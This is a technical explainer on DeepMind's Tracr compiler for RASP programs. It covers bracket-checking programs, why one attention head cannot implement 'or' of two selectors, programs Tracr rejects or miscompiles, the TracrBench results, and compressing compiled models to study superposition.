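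The program treats the two bracket types separately, so it doesn't check whether they are properly nested. It accepts "({)}" because both balances stay at zero or above and end at zero, even though the brackets cross. Dyck-2 excludes such strings. The language the program accepts is Shuffle-Dyck-2, and the function is called `make_shuffle_dyck` in DeepMind's code.

Level 2 of `dyck-2` contains four heads, which calculate the fractions of opening and closing brackets for both types. In `pair_balance`, the compiler could merge the heads' level with the subtraction after it. In `dyck-2`, level 2 also contains the MLP for `length - 1`. This one MLP is enough to prevent the merge, so the model gets an extra pair of layers. Each of the model's attention layers has room for four heads, even if it uses only one or none.

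Longer inputs create a problem for the test whether a balance is zero. For a maximum length of L, the smallest positive balance in the inferred value set is

```
1/(L − 1) − 1/L = 1 / (L·(L − 1))
```

so the step formula for numerical inputs needs a steepness of at least 2·L·(L − 1). For a length of eight this is 112, which is above the default `mlp_exactness` of 100. For a length of 11, the default would turn a balance of exactly zero into 0.45 for "true" and 0.55 for "false". The "and" of the two bracket types would then come out as "false", and the model would reject every balanced string. Setting `mlp_exactness` to 220 or more avoids this.

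## Combining selectors with and, or and not in one attention head

The original RASP lets a program join selectors with "and", "or" and "not", entry by entry. Weiss and colleagues use "and" in a program called double histogram, which counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. With the names slightly changed, its last steps are

```
same_count = select(hist, hist, ==)      marks tokens that occur equally often
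is_first   = select(first, True, ==)     marks first occurrences
hist2      = selector_width(same_count and is_first)
```

On "xacx", `hist` contains the number of times each token occurs, [2, 1, 1, 2], and `first` is 1 where a token occurs for the first time, [1, 1, 1, 0]. One token, "x", occurs twice and two tokens, "a" and "c", occur once, so the output is [1, 2, 2, 1]. Without `is_first`, the program would count "x" twice.

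An attention head has only one W_QK, so Tracr can use a combined selector directly only if a single matrix can represent it. Suppose selectors A and B have direct attention matrices M_A and M_B. For example, one head can implement "A or B" if some matrix and some BOS score β make attention, at large inverse temperature, spread evenly over the positions that A or B selects and go to BOS if there are none. Two separate heads can't replace this one, because they would produce an average over A's positions and an average over B's, which don't determine the average over the combined set.

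In what follows, a and b are the scores that M_A and M_B give to a pair of positions. Both are 0 or 1.

### Not

The selector `not select(k, q, p)` is the same as `select(k, q, not p)`. The compiler can therefore swap the zeros and ones in the direct attention matrix and leave β at 1/2.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the matrix. The scores are then −1 where A holds and 0 where it doesn't, and β becomes −1/2 for an aggregate or 0 for selector width. For `not same_count`, the row for the first "x" in "xacx" is [−1, 0, 0, −1] with BOS at −1/2, so the head attends to "a" and "c". If all tokens occurred equally often, every score in the row would be −1, and the head would attend to BOS.

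However, reversing the sign causes a problem at the BOS position. That position still gives every other token a score of 0, but it now gives itself −1/2, so it would attend to all the other tokens and copy their average instead of staying empty. An extra entry of 1 in the row and column for `tokens:bos` would fix this by raising its score for itself to 1/2. Negating the predicate avoids the problem.

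### And, and nor

The compiler could implement "and" by adding the two matrices. The sum a + b is 2 where both selectors hold and at most 1 elsewhere, so a BOS score of β = 3/2 separates the two cases. For selector width, β is 2 because BOS must tie with the selected positions. The next table shows this sum and two others that work the same way.

| a | b | a + b | −a − b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
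| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | | A and B | A nor B | A and not B |
| β for an aggregate | | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| β for selector width | | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With β at 2 and the usual factor of 100, the scores for `hist2` on "xacx" are as follows, leaving out the row for BOS:

```
           BOS     x     a     c     x
x          200   200   100   100   100
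a          200   100   200   200     0
c          200   100   200   200     0
x          200   200   100   100   100
```

BOS ties for the highest score with one token in the rows for "x" and with two tokens in the other rows, so its attention weights are [1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2]. The MLP for selector width converts these weights into the correct counts, [1, 2, 2, 1].

"Nor" selects the positions where neither selector holds. In an aggregate over `same_count nor is_first`, the row for "a" has the scores [−1, −2, −2, 0] with BOS at −1/2, so the head attends only to the last "x". In the rows for "x", every token satisfies at least one condition, so the highest token score is −1 and the head attends to BOS.

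Adding matrices also works for longer chains of "and". With m selectors, a position that satisfies all of them scores m, any other position scores at most m − 1, and β is m − 1/2. Some of the selectors can be negated by changing their predicates.

These constructions can't be chained freely, so they don't cover every combination, even though "and" and "not" together can express every other boolean operator. After "not", the scores still have two possible values, so the result can be the input of another operator. After "and", the scores can be 0, 1 or 2. Softmax hides the difference between 0 and 1 in the attention weights, but the next operator has to work with the scores.

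For example, `not (same_count and is_first)` should select both "x"s in the row for "a". Reversing the sign of the sum gives the scores [−1, −2, −2, 0], so the head attends only to the last "x". The same scores appeared above for "nor", which is a different operator.

### Why adding the matrices fails for or

For "or", the sum a + b is 0 where neither selector holds and positive everywhere else, so a β of 1/2 correctly places BOS between the unselected and selected positions. The selected positions should all score the same, but the sum is 2 where both selectors hold and 1 where only one does.

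In the row for the first "x", `same_count or is_first` holds at all four positions, so each should get a weight of 1/4. But after multiplication by the inverse temperature of 100, the scores are [200, 100, 100, 100], and the first position gets all but about 10⁻⁴³ of the attention. A smaller inverse temperature doesn't help. At 1, the first position gets 0.43, the other three get 0.16 each, and BOS gets 0.10. The gap between a score of 2 (both selectors hold) and 1 (only one holds) is as large as the gap between 1 and 0 (neither holds), so any factor that suppresses unselected positions also suppresses those where only one selector holds.

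Giving the matrices different weights doesn't help either. If the score is αa + γb, "or" requires α + γ = α = γ, which holds only when both weights are zero. A weighted sum can represent 10 of the 16 possible operators on two selectors. Four of these select exactly one combination of a and b, four depend on only one selector, and two are constant. The other six, including "or" and "exclusive or", can't be represented this way.

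This problem doesn't arise in some programs. If A and B never hold at the same position, the sum is 0 or 1 and "or" works with β at 1/2. "Or" also works in an example from Weiss and colleagues, where one selector always picks position 1 and the other picks the opposite position. When both pick the same position, that position scores 2, but there is no other selected position that could lose attention as a result.

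Counting offers another way out, because the widths of selectors obey

```
width(A or B) = width(A) + width(B) − width(A and B)
```

For the first "x", this gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The calculation uses three heads and a weighted sum of numerical s-ops. It gives only the count, so it doesn't help an aggregate that has to average or copy values from the selected positions.

### Lemma F.1

A head isn't limited to weighted sums of M_A and M_B. Its matrix could also have entries that link A's queries to B's keys, for instance. Lindner and colleagues prove in their Lemma F.1 that this extra freedom is almost never enough for "or". The lemma has these premises:

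- The query and key s-ops of A and B occupy four separate, orthogonal subspaces.
- The matrix W reads only those subspaces, with the queries as rows and the keys as columns.
- For some β, the attention weights approach those of "A or B" as the temperature T goes to zero, which means that T⁻¹ grows without limit.
- Neither predicate is constant, so each is true for some pairs of values and false for others.

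The proof also assumes that any combination of values can occur in an input.

Since B isn't constant, it has a query value and a key value for which it holds, with one-hot vectors q_B¹ and k_B¹. "A or B" then selects every token with this key value, whatever its key value for A. Two such tokens with different key values for A, k_A and k_A′, must have equal scores:

```
(q_A + q_B¹) W (k_A − k_A′)ᵀ = 0
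q_A W (k_A − k_A′)ᵀ = −q_B¹ W (k_A − k_A′)ᵀ
```

The right-hand side of the second line doesn't contain q_A, so A's query contributes the same amount to the score difference whatever its value.

B also has a pair of values for which it fails, q_B⁰ and k_B⁰. For tokens with this key value, the selection depends on A alone. The difference between two of their scores is

```
(q_A + q_B⁰) W (k_A − k_A′)ᵀ = (q_B⁰ − q_B¹) W (k_A − k_A′)ᵀ
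```

which again doesn't contain q_A, so every query value of A ranks these tokens in the same order. If "A or B" selects any of them, it must select exactly those with the highest score. Two query values of A must therefore select the same keys, unless one of them selects none.

All nonzero rows of M_A are therefore identical, so M_A has rank 1. Equivalently, A's predicate is true exactly when the query meets one condition and the key meets another. The same argument with A and B swapped proves this for B. If one predicate is constant instead, "A or B" is either always true or the same as the other selector, and one head can represent it.

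(The printed proof states after its first step that q_A W k_Aᵀ = q_A W k_A′ᵀ. This doesn't follow if W links B's queries to A's keys, but the weaker equation above is enough for the conclusion.)

The condition "the query is x and the key is a" has rank 1, and so does a condition on the key alone, such as `is_first`. Most comparisons have higher rank. For an s-op with m possible values, `==` gives the identity matrix and `<=` gives a triangular matrix, both of rank m.

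### The cases the lemma leaves open

Lindner and colleagues leave three cases to future work: some values may never occur together, the selectors may share input s-ops, or both predicates may have rank 1. The double histogram falls outside the lemma because `same_count` uses `hist` for both its queries and its keys, which therefore don't have separate subspaces. Even so, one input is enough to rule out a matrix for `same_count or is_first` that reads only these variables. On "xxaaa", the variables are

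```
hist  = [2, 2, 3, 3, 3]
first = [1, 0, 1, 0, 0]
```

For the first "x" as the query, the score of a key is a sum u(hist) + v(first), since each variable contributes separately. "Or" selects positions 0, 1 and 2, so their scores must be equal:

```
u(2) + v(1) = u(2) + v(0) = u(3) + v(1)
```

So v(1) = v(0) and u(2) = u(3). But then position 3 also has the same score, u(3) + v(0), although neither selector holds there.

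This argument works whenever, for some query, each selector accepts some keys and rejects others, and all four combinations of accepting and rejecting can occur in the input. It also settles the question about rank-1 predicates under the lemma's other premises. "Or" is possible only if one selector ignores the key and so selects either all keys or none for each query.

In that case a suitable matrix does exist. Let A hold when its query condition f is 1, and let B hold when its query condition h and its key condition l are both 1. A's query can contribute 2 − l to the score if f is 1 and nothing otherwise. B's query can contribute l if h is 1 and l − 1 otherwise. The totals are

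| f | h | Score of a key | Selected with β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | every token |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | every token |
| 0 | 1 | l | tokens with l = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | l − 1 | none, so the head attends to BOS |

### A correction from LessWrong

Lindner and colleagues were originally wrong about "and" as well. When they presented Tracr on LessWrong, the commenter Gurkenglas asked whether "and" wasn't just the sum of the two matrices. The entries would be 0, 1 or 2, and at a low temperature, softmax would treat the 1s like 0s as long as a dummy token scored 2.

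One commenter objected that a logical "and" must return 0 or 1, and referred to the draft's appendix. Gurkenglas answered that the appendix left out the softmax, which turns scores of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 into only two different weights. The next objection was that a single head could not implement the pattern without exponential growth. But the proposal already used a single head, and the ranks of the matrices only add up.

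vlad m, writing for the Tracr team, then accepted that softmax gets around the argument in the appendix, but saw a conflict with default values. A dummy token that always scores 2 receives attention in every row, not only in empty ones. The team had left the feature out of the first release because it hadn't needed it, while default values came up often. Gurkenglas replied that a BOS score of 1.5 removes the conflict, and that 0.5 gives "or" when at most one condition is true. The team agreed and expected that support for "and" would be easy to add.

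In the revised paper, Lindner and colleagues include the construction with both BOS scores, 3/2 and 2, and thank Gurkenglas for finding the mistake. Their impossibility result now concerns "or". They still didn't add general boolean operators to the compiler, because none of the constructions could be combined freely. They don't consider this restriction severe, since they could write programs without these operators for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues describe.

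### Merging the predicates

If two selectors have the same keys and the same queries, the programmer can join their predicates instead of their matrices. This works for every boolean operator and any amount of nesting, because the compiler treats the joined predicate like any other. For example, one selector can pick both neighbours of each position:

```
neighbours = select(indices, indices, k == q - 1 or k == q + 1)
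```

The direct attention matrix contains only zeros and ones, and the head is no larger than for a single condition. Lindner and colleagues say this is the one case they implemented.

The method covers more programs than it may seem to at first. If one selector uses `indices - 1` as its query and the other uses `indices`, the subtraction can move into the predicate. A constant query can disappear in the same way. The example with position 1 and the opposite position, for instance, becomes

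```
select(indices, length - indices - 1, k == 1 or k == q)
```

### Storing pairs of values

If the selectors use different s-ops, the program can first combine these s-ops. One SequenceMap stores each pair of query values as a single value, and another does the same for the keys:

```
query_both = (query_A, query_B)
key_both   = (key_A, key_B)
joined     = select(key_both, query_both, any combination of the two predicates)
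```

The two original selectors now share their inputs, so merging the predicates works again. Lemma F.1 doesn't apply, because the head reads new variables that an earlier MLP computed.

A transformer can therefore support arbitrary combinations of conditions if it has enough room for the new variables. *Boolean RASP*, a version of the language in which all values are true or false, allows any boolean combination of values at the query and key positions as the condition for attention. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows how to compile Boolean RASP programs into masked hard-attention transformers and how to translate such transformers back into programs. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) uses this equivalence in a proof about how hard it is to analyse transformers. Lemma F.1 is compatible with these results because it restricts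 what one head can do with given variables, not what a whole transformer can compute.

For Tracr, the price is the size of the product. Writing |s| for the number of possible values of an s-op s, the additional dimensions in the residual stream are

```
|query_A| · |query_B| + |key_A| · |key_B|
```

and the direct attention matrix has

```
|query_A| · |query_B| · |key_A| · |key_B|
```

entries. The SequenceMaps also need one hidden unit for each pair, and the head has to wait for their MLP, which can add two layers to the model. If each of the four s-ops has n possible values, the costs are as follows.

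| n | Additional dimensions (2n²) | Entries with pairs (n⁴) | Entries when adding two matrices for "and" (2n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 625 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |

Adding matrices requires no extra dimensions. For m selectors with n values per s-op, the pairs become groups of m values, so the queries and keys each need n^m dimensions and the matrix has n^(2m) entries.

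When the selectors share some s-ops, the program can store fewer pairs. For example, a program that finds earlier occurrences of the same token needs both `tokens` and `indices` as queries and as keys, so one s-op of token-index pairs can serve as both query and key. This s-op takes 20 dimensions for a vocabulary of four symbols and a maximum length of five. For 1,000 symbols and 100 positions, it takes 100,000 dimensions, and the direct attention matrix has 10 billion entries.

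The double histogram can avoid most of this cost in its last step, because `is_first` depends only on the key. Instead of storing every pair of `hist` and `first`, the program can store `hist` at first occurrences and −1 everywhere else:

```
rep_count = hist if first else -1
hist2     = selector_width(select(rep_count, hist, ==))
```

No query has the value −1, so the selector does not select repeated tokens. With a maximum length of five, `rep_count` takes seven dimensions instead of the 12 that the full set of pairs would take.

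## Programs that Tracr rejects or compiles wrongly

Tracr stops with an error message on most RASP features it doesn't support, but it compiles some other programs without warning into models that return wrong answers. RASP also can't express certain computations that trained transformers perform, so no compiler could produce them from a RASP program.

### Programs that stop with an error

The compiler runs a *static validator* before it traces a program into a graph. The validator works backwards from the output, checking the encodings and default values of each expression. It needs neither an input nor the vocabulary, and it lists all the problems it finds in one error message.

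While inferring the value sets, the compiler checks whether the program averages numbers other than 0 and 1, since this can depend on the vocabulary. It waits until the last pass, when all the blocks are finished, to check that the program uses `tokens`.

| Rejected | Reason | Usual rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` or `indices` marked as numerical | the embedding writes them as one-hot codes | a Map that copies the values into a numerical s-op |
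| numerical keys or queries in a selector | W_QK needs an entry for each pair of values | a Map to a categorical s-op |
| an aggregate with different input and output encodings | the head copies dimensions one to one | a Map before or after the aggregate |
| a default other than "None" (categorical) or 0 (numerical) | an empty row copies zeros from the BOS position | a correction with selector width |
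| a SequenceMap with a numerical input or output, unless it is a weighted sum | the MLP looks up pairs of one-hot codes | Maps to categorical s-ops |
| a weighted sum with a categorical input or output | the MLP adds numbers | Maps to numerical s-ops |
| a numerical average of anything but 0s and 1s | the rule for value sets covers only these | averages of 0-or-1 indicators |
| a program without `tokens` | the compiler takes the vocabulary from the `tokens` node | `tokens` as an extra input that doesn't affect the result |

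The rule about aggregates is a restriction of the compiler, not of attention. If W_OV had the number v in the row for `tokens:v`, a head could turn one-hot codes into numbers and average them in a single step. But the function that builds the head pairs each input dimension with one output dimension, so it needs the same number of both. (The error message for this case prints the two encodings under each other's labels, so a reader should swap them.)

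Other default values take a little more work. Suppose that `prev_x`, which marks the positions just after an "x", should be 1/2 where there is no previous token. The program can test for an empty row and add the default there:

```
empty  = (selector_width(before) == 0)
result = prev_x + 1/2 · empty
```

On "xacx", `prev_x` is [0, 1, 0, 0] and `empty` is [1, 0, 0, 0], so the result is [1/2, 1, 0, 0]. The correction adds an attention head and some MLP units. It doesn't work for categorical aggregates, because later lookup tables turn "None" into "None" again. The programmer can instead change the selector so that no row is empty, for example by letting the first position select itself.

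The requirement to use `tokens` affects programs whose output depends only on position. One task in Thurnherr and Scheurer's dataset is to output the parity of each index, which turns [5, 5, 5, 5] into [0, 1, 0, 1]. The obvious program, `indices % 2`, doesn't use `tokens`, so Tracr can't compile it. A SequenceMap of `indices` and `tokens` that ignores its second input gives the same result and compiles, but it needs a hidden unit for every pair of index and token. Programs that use `length` usually meet the requirement already, because DeepMind's version of `length` builds its selector from `tokens`. Programs don't have to use `indices`, because the compiler can list the positions from the maximum length.

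Judging from the code, the static validator can also miss errors. It tracks visited expressions by name, so if two expressions share a name, it may skip the second and everything that only the second uses.

### A mean that compiles to the wrong answer

A program that should compute the mean of the tokens runs into several of these rules. The programmer can't mark `tokens` as numerical. Converting them to numbers with a Map doesn't help either if the vocabulary is {1, 2, 3, 4}, because the compiler refuses to average numbers other than 0 and 1. But if everything stays categorical, the program compiles:

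```
mean = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, true), tokens)
```

For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], RASP returns 2.5 at every position. In the compiled model, the head gives each token a weight of 1/4, averages their one-hot codes and writes

```
mean:1   mean:2   mean:3   mean:4
 1/4      1/4      1/4      1/4
```

The model can't return 2.5, which is not in the aggregate's value set. The unembedding selects the largest of the four entries. Since they are equal, the choice depends on rounding and the order of the dimensions, and the model incorrectly returns one of the numbers 1 to 4.

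The static validator finds nothing wrong with this program. The keys and queries are categorical, the aggregate has the same encoding on both sides, and its default is "None". A correct program that copies single tokens has all the same properties. The difference is how many different values a position selects, and that can depend on the input. For example, this program finds the position of an "x":

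```
where_x = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, k == "x"), indices)
```

where k is the key value. It works as long as the input contains only one "x". On "xacx", however, RASP averages the positions 0 and 3 to 1.5, while the compiled model writes 1/2 into the dimensions for 0 and 3 and returns one of them.

The compiler could prove that some programs are safe. If a selector's keys are `indices` and each row of its direct attention matrix contains at most one 1, no position can select two others, because no two positions have the same index. The selectors in `prev` and in the reverse program meet this condition. But the last selector in `sort_unique` uses `target_pos` as its key, whose values are all different only if the input has no duplicates. To settle such cases in general, the compiler would have to try every input, which is impractical. According to a comment in the code, such models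 "silently give incorrect outputs" and DeepMind has no static check for them.

The mean itself has a rewrite that compiles correctly. The program first computes what fraction of the input each number makes up, and then combines the fractions:

```
all  = select(tokens, tokens, true)
f_v  = aggregate(all, tokens == v)          for v = 1, 2, 3, 4
mean = 1·f_1 + 2·f_2 + 3·f_3 + 4·f_4
```

If the comparisons are numerical, each aggregate averages only 0s and 1s, which the compiler allows. For [1, 2, 3, 4], all four fractions are 1/4, and the weighted sum is 2.5. The model uses one head for every number in the vocabulary, though a single head with a different W_OV would be enough. The last line also takes three operations, because a weighted sum in Tracr has only two inputs.

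### Running a program on sample inputs

Tracr also has a *dynamic validator*, which runs the RASP program on an input chosen by the programmer. The programmer has to call it separately because the compiler doesn't. If a categorical aggregate returns a value that is neither "None" nor one of its input values, the validator reports that the selector requires averaging. For example, it flags a categorical aggregate that computes the mean of [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2.5 is not among the tokens.

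This test can miss errors, because an average can happen to equal one of the input values. The program `where_x` behaves as follows on three inputs.

| Input | RASP | Compiled model | Dynamic validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xaca" | 0 | 0 | no problem found |
| "xacx" | 1.5 | 0 or 3 | reports the aggregate |
| "xaxc" | 1 | 0 or 2 | no problem found |

On "xaxc", the average of positions 0 and 2 is 1. This is a valid index, so the validator accepts it, but the compiled model has nothing in the dimension for 1 and can't return it. The mean program has the same problem on [1, 2, 3], whose average is 2. A single sample input is therefore not enough to check a program, even if it exercises every line.

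For numerical aggregates, the dynamic validator reports any input value other than 0 or 1. This is stricter than the compiler's check, which first truncates each value to an integer. For example, the compiler lets a program average the values of `frac_prevs`, because 1/2 and 1/3 both become 0, but the dynamic validator reports these fractions.

The dynamic validator runs the program without a causal mask, so its results can be wrong for a model that uses causal attention. The comment at the top of the file describes an evaluator that applies causal masks, but the code contains none.

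It also never runs the compiled model, so it can't find errors that arise in the weights. These include the negative numbers that some Maps turn into zero and the steps that are not steep enough for long inputs. Even a recommended rewrite can cause an error of this sort. Suppose a program counts, for each position, how many positions have the same value of `frac_prevs`. Selectors need categorical keys and queries, so the programmer first converts the fractions with a Map:

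```
frac_cat = categorical copy of frac_prevs
same     = selector_width(select(frac_cat, frac_cat, ==))
```

On "xxac", the fractions are [1, 1, 2/3, 1/2], and the correct counts are [2, 2, 1, 1]. But when Tracr compiles the program for a maximum length of five, the value set it infers doesn't contain 2/3, so the Map's MLP treats 2/3 as 1/2. The compiled model then matches the last two positions with each other and returns [2, 2, 2, 2]. Both validators accept the program.

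The most reliable test is to compare the compiled model's output with the RASP program's on many inputs. DeepMind's integration tests compare these outputs for a library of programs, usually with one input per test case, and allow numerical outputs to differ by about 0.5%.

### Computations that RASP can't express

Lindner and colleagues report that they compiled programs for all the tasks in Weiss and colleagues' paper, although they had to modify a few of them. They also explain how to rewrite any RASP program to fit Tracr's restrictions, so in practice the restrictions mainly make programs longer and models larger. But Weiss and colleagues chose their tasks to demonstrate RASP, and tasks such as sorting, counting and checking brackets have one definite answer at each position, unlike some of the things language models do.

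Language models usually return a probability for every possible next token, and researchers who reverse-engineer them often find components that make certain tokens more or less likely, depending on the preceding text. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP can't model this kind of computation, though an extension might. A RASP program can calculate a single probability. For instance, `frac_prevs` crudely estimates the chance that the next token is "x". But the compiler accepts only one s-op as the output, and a numerical s-op holds one number per position, so a program can't output a full distribution over the vocabulary.

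RASP's selectors also give every selected position the same weight. A program can imitate some unequal weights by combining several heads. The sum

```
1/2 · prev_x + 1/2 · frac_prevs
```

gives the previous token more influence than the others. However, the programmer has to choose these factors in advance, whereas a trained attention head can calculate a different weight for each token from its content.

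Loops are another limit, since the number of steps in a RASP program can't depend on the input. *ALTA* (2025) describes a later language and compiler, inspired by RASP and Tracr, that support loops. Lindner and colleagues mention a proposal for constructing transformers that is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, but they say it is purely theoretical and its practical advantages and drawbacks compared with RASP are unclear.

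A compiled model has a fixed vocabulary and maximum input length. The RASP program for reversing a sequence works at any length, but the programmer has to recompile it for longer inputs or new symbols.

A variant of RASP called C-RASP avoids the limit on length. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, use it to estimate how many examples a transformer needs to learn a given program. C-RASP programs compile to transformers with causal softmax attention that accept inputs of any length. Each variable is either true or false at a position or holds a count. The basic counting operation is

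```
C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where P(j) is true
```

and programs can add, subtract and compare counts. To check brackets of one type, for example, a program can count the opening and closing brackets so far and compare the two numbers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a version with nine variables. The transformer's width is about twice the number of variables plus a constant, however long the input is. The width of Tracr's `pair_balance`, by contrast, increases by one for every additional position.

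C-RASP achieves this by dropping general selectors. The condition P(j) depends only on the position being counted, so a program can't directly compare a key with a query. To count earlier copies of the current token, it must count each symbol in the alphabet separately and then pick the right count. The alphabet must be finite, as in Tracr.

### How hard it is to write valid programs

The restrictions matter because researchers need many compiled models to test an interpretability tool, and somebody has to write a program for each. Thurnherr and Scheurer created TracrBench to provide a ready-made collection and to measure how well language models could write such programs. They chose 121 simple tasks, most of them suggested by language models, and asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. Only 49 of the programs were correct, so they wrote the other 72 by hand.

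A program had to pass five tests:

1. It runs without errors in RASP.
2. It gives the correct output on 1,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens, according to a Python function written by hand.
3. Tracr's validator accepts it.
4. It compiles to transformer weights.
5. The compiled transformer gives the correct output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The fifth test can catch errors that the validator misses, such as the one in `where_x` on "xaxc", if one of the random inputs triggers them.

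Most programs in the collection use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer set aside 20 programs as examples and tested several language models on the remaining 101 tasks. The prompt explained RASP and included parts of Tracr's source code, and each model had up to five attempts per task. With all 20 examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 tasks, or 56%. Claude 3 Opus solved 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45%. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96% of the same tasks when it wrote ordinary Python instead of RASP.

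The models succeeded mostly on short programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer calculated a score that weights each task by the number of RASP functions in its program. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.29 out of 1, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.31.

Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models did worse in RASP than in Python because they had seen little RASP code in training. The RASP tests were also harder to pass, because a program could implement the right algorithm and still fail if Tracr rejected it or compiled it wrongly. The overall pass rates don't separate these two causes. The newest model in the comparison dates from June 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the difficulties to diminish as language models improved.

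## Compressing a compiled model with a learned embedding

A compiled model looks unlike a trained one because its wide residual stream contains mostly zeros. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to fit compiled models into a smaller stream without changing the program they run. This would make the models more efficient and more realistic, and researchers would still know which algorithm they implement.

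The experiments also provided a way to study *superposition*, a network's ability to represent more features than it has dimensions. A stream with d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. Any further features must overlap with others, so a layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of the rest. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Earlier studies had examined superposition in networks with one or two layers trained on very simple tasks. With a compiled model, researchers can choose d, force a multi-step algorithm into that space and see which of its known variables overlap.

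### One matrix for every read and write

The method leaves all of Tracr's weights as they are and adds one matrix W, with D rows and d columns. D is the width of the compiled stream and d is the smaller width. Row i of W, or w_i, is the direction in the small stream that stores the i-th original dimension. The unchanged layers still need inputs with D entries, so the model expands the stream before each layer and compresses the layer's output afterwards. If the row vector r is the small stream at one position, and x is the usual embedding with D entries, the model computes

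```
start:        r = x W
each layer:   r becomes r + layer(r Wᵀ) W
end:          output = unembed(r Wᵀ)
```

All layers share the same matrix W, so training adjusts few parameters. For `frac_prevs`, W reduces 14 dimensions to six and has 84 entries.

If the model writes a vector x to the stream and reads it straight back, it gets x W Wᵀ. Entry j of the result is

```
read_j = sum over i of x_i · (w_i · w_j)
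```

The matrix WWᵀ contains these dot products. A diagonal entry of 1 means that the compression preserves the feature at full strength, and a value near 0 means that the feature is lost. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between features. In the original model this matrix is the identity. A compressed model can't reproduce the identity exactly, because the rank of WWᵀ is at most d.

Lindner and colleagues write the overlap matrix as WᵀW, which doesn't match their definition of W. If W is D × d, then WᵀW is d × d and compares the compressed dimensions with each other. For a `frac_prevs` model with d = 8, that would be an 8 × 8 matrix instead of the 14 × 14 matrix needed to compare the original features. The discrepancy probably comes from the code, which stores the matrix as d × D, so that WᵀW is correct there.

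A compressed model can still work when the directions in its embedding overlap. Suppose a one-hot variable has three possible values, and W stores them in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2, so [1, 0, 0] is read back as [1, −1/2, −1/2]. If a selector compares two such variables with `==`, the interference affects both the query and the key. The attention score is then 150 for a match and −75 otherwise, instead of 100 and 0, so the head still attends to the right positions.

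The same arrangement fails for `<=`. If the variable is `indices`, the query with index 2 should give all three keys the same score, but their scores are −75, 0 and 75. The head would attend only to the last position instead of averaging over all three. How far a variable can shrink therefore depends on both its sparsity and the operations that read it.

### Training the matrix

Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs:

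```
L_out   = loss(f(x), f_W(x))
L_layer = sum over layers i of (h_i(x) − h_W,i(x))²
```

Here x is an input sequence, f(x) is the compiled model's output and h_i(x) is the output of its layer i. The versions with W are the corresponding outputs of the compressed model. The output loss is squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones. It compares the compressed model with the compiled model, not with the RASP program, so the compressed model would be trained to reproduce any compilation errors.

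The layer loss is meant to preserve the algorithm. With the output loss alone, W could produce the right answers through intermediate results quite different from the compiled model's. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and found that other weightings led to similar results.

They trained W with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, for 300,000 steps of 256 inputs each. The weight decay was 0.1, and the learning rate fell linearly from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. Each run took between one and four hours on two CPU cores. This is a lot of training for such small tasks, since `frac_prevs` has only 1,364 possible inputs with four symbols and at most five tokens, and each run processed about 77 million.

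Lindner and colleagues chose a single shared matrix for simplicity. Using a different matrix for each layer, using separate matrices for reading and writing, or also training the original weights would give the model more freedom. They note that such models might be more realistic but would be less constrained by the original computation.

### What the compressed `frac_prevs` model keeps

Lindner and colleagues reduced the residual stream of the compiled `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to about six with almost no loss of performance. Below six, performance got worse.

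The program only needs to know whether a token is "x", so the compressed model can drop three of the 14 features, the ones for "a", "b" and "c". If another of the 14 is for padding, as inferred earlier, the model can drop that too. A stream of six dimensions must then either store some of the remaining ten features in overlapping directions or drop more of them.

To see what W had learned, Lindner and colleagues examined the overlap matrix of a model with d = 8:

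| Features | In the compressed stream |
|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | mostly in separate dimensions, but `tokens:x` and `is_x` partly overlap |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | dropped |
| `indices` | in directions that overlap with one another |

The overlap among the indices agrees with earlier work on superposition, because a position never has two indices at once. `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlap for a different reason, which is that they carry nearly the same information. Both are 1 at every "x" once the first MLP has run, so they aren't sparse relative to each other. Earlier toy models of superposition mostly used independent features, but programs often calculate one variable from another. Lindner and colleagues suggest further experiments on how this shared information affects superposition.

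For comparison, the model was also compressed with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PCA doesn't account for what later layers use. If the input tokens are random, for example, `tokens:a` varies as much as `tokens:x`, although only `tokens:x` affects the answer. The output variable `frac_prevs` varies less than either because it is an average. Unlike PCA, the trained matrix kept the features the task needs and discarded the rest.

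### A different encoding in `sort_unique`

The second case study was `sort_unique`, which finds each token's target position by counting the smaller tokens, then moves the token there. The compressed model sorted with almost perfect accuracy. To check whether it still worked in the same way as the compiled model, Lindner and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. The average stayed at about 0.8, even though the layer loss penalised differences between these outputs during training.

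They traced the discrepancy to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores this variable as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model used only one dimension for it, so they concluded that the compressed model had apparently switched to a numerical encoding.

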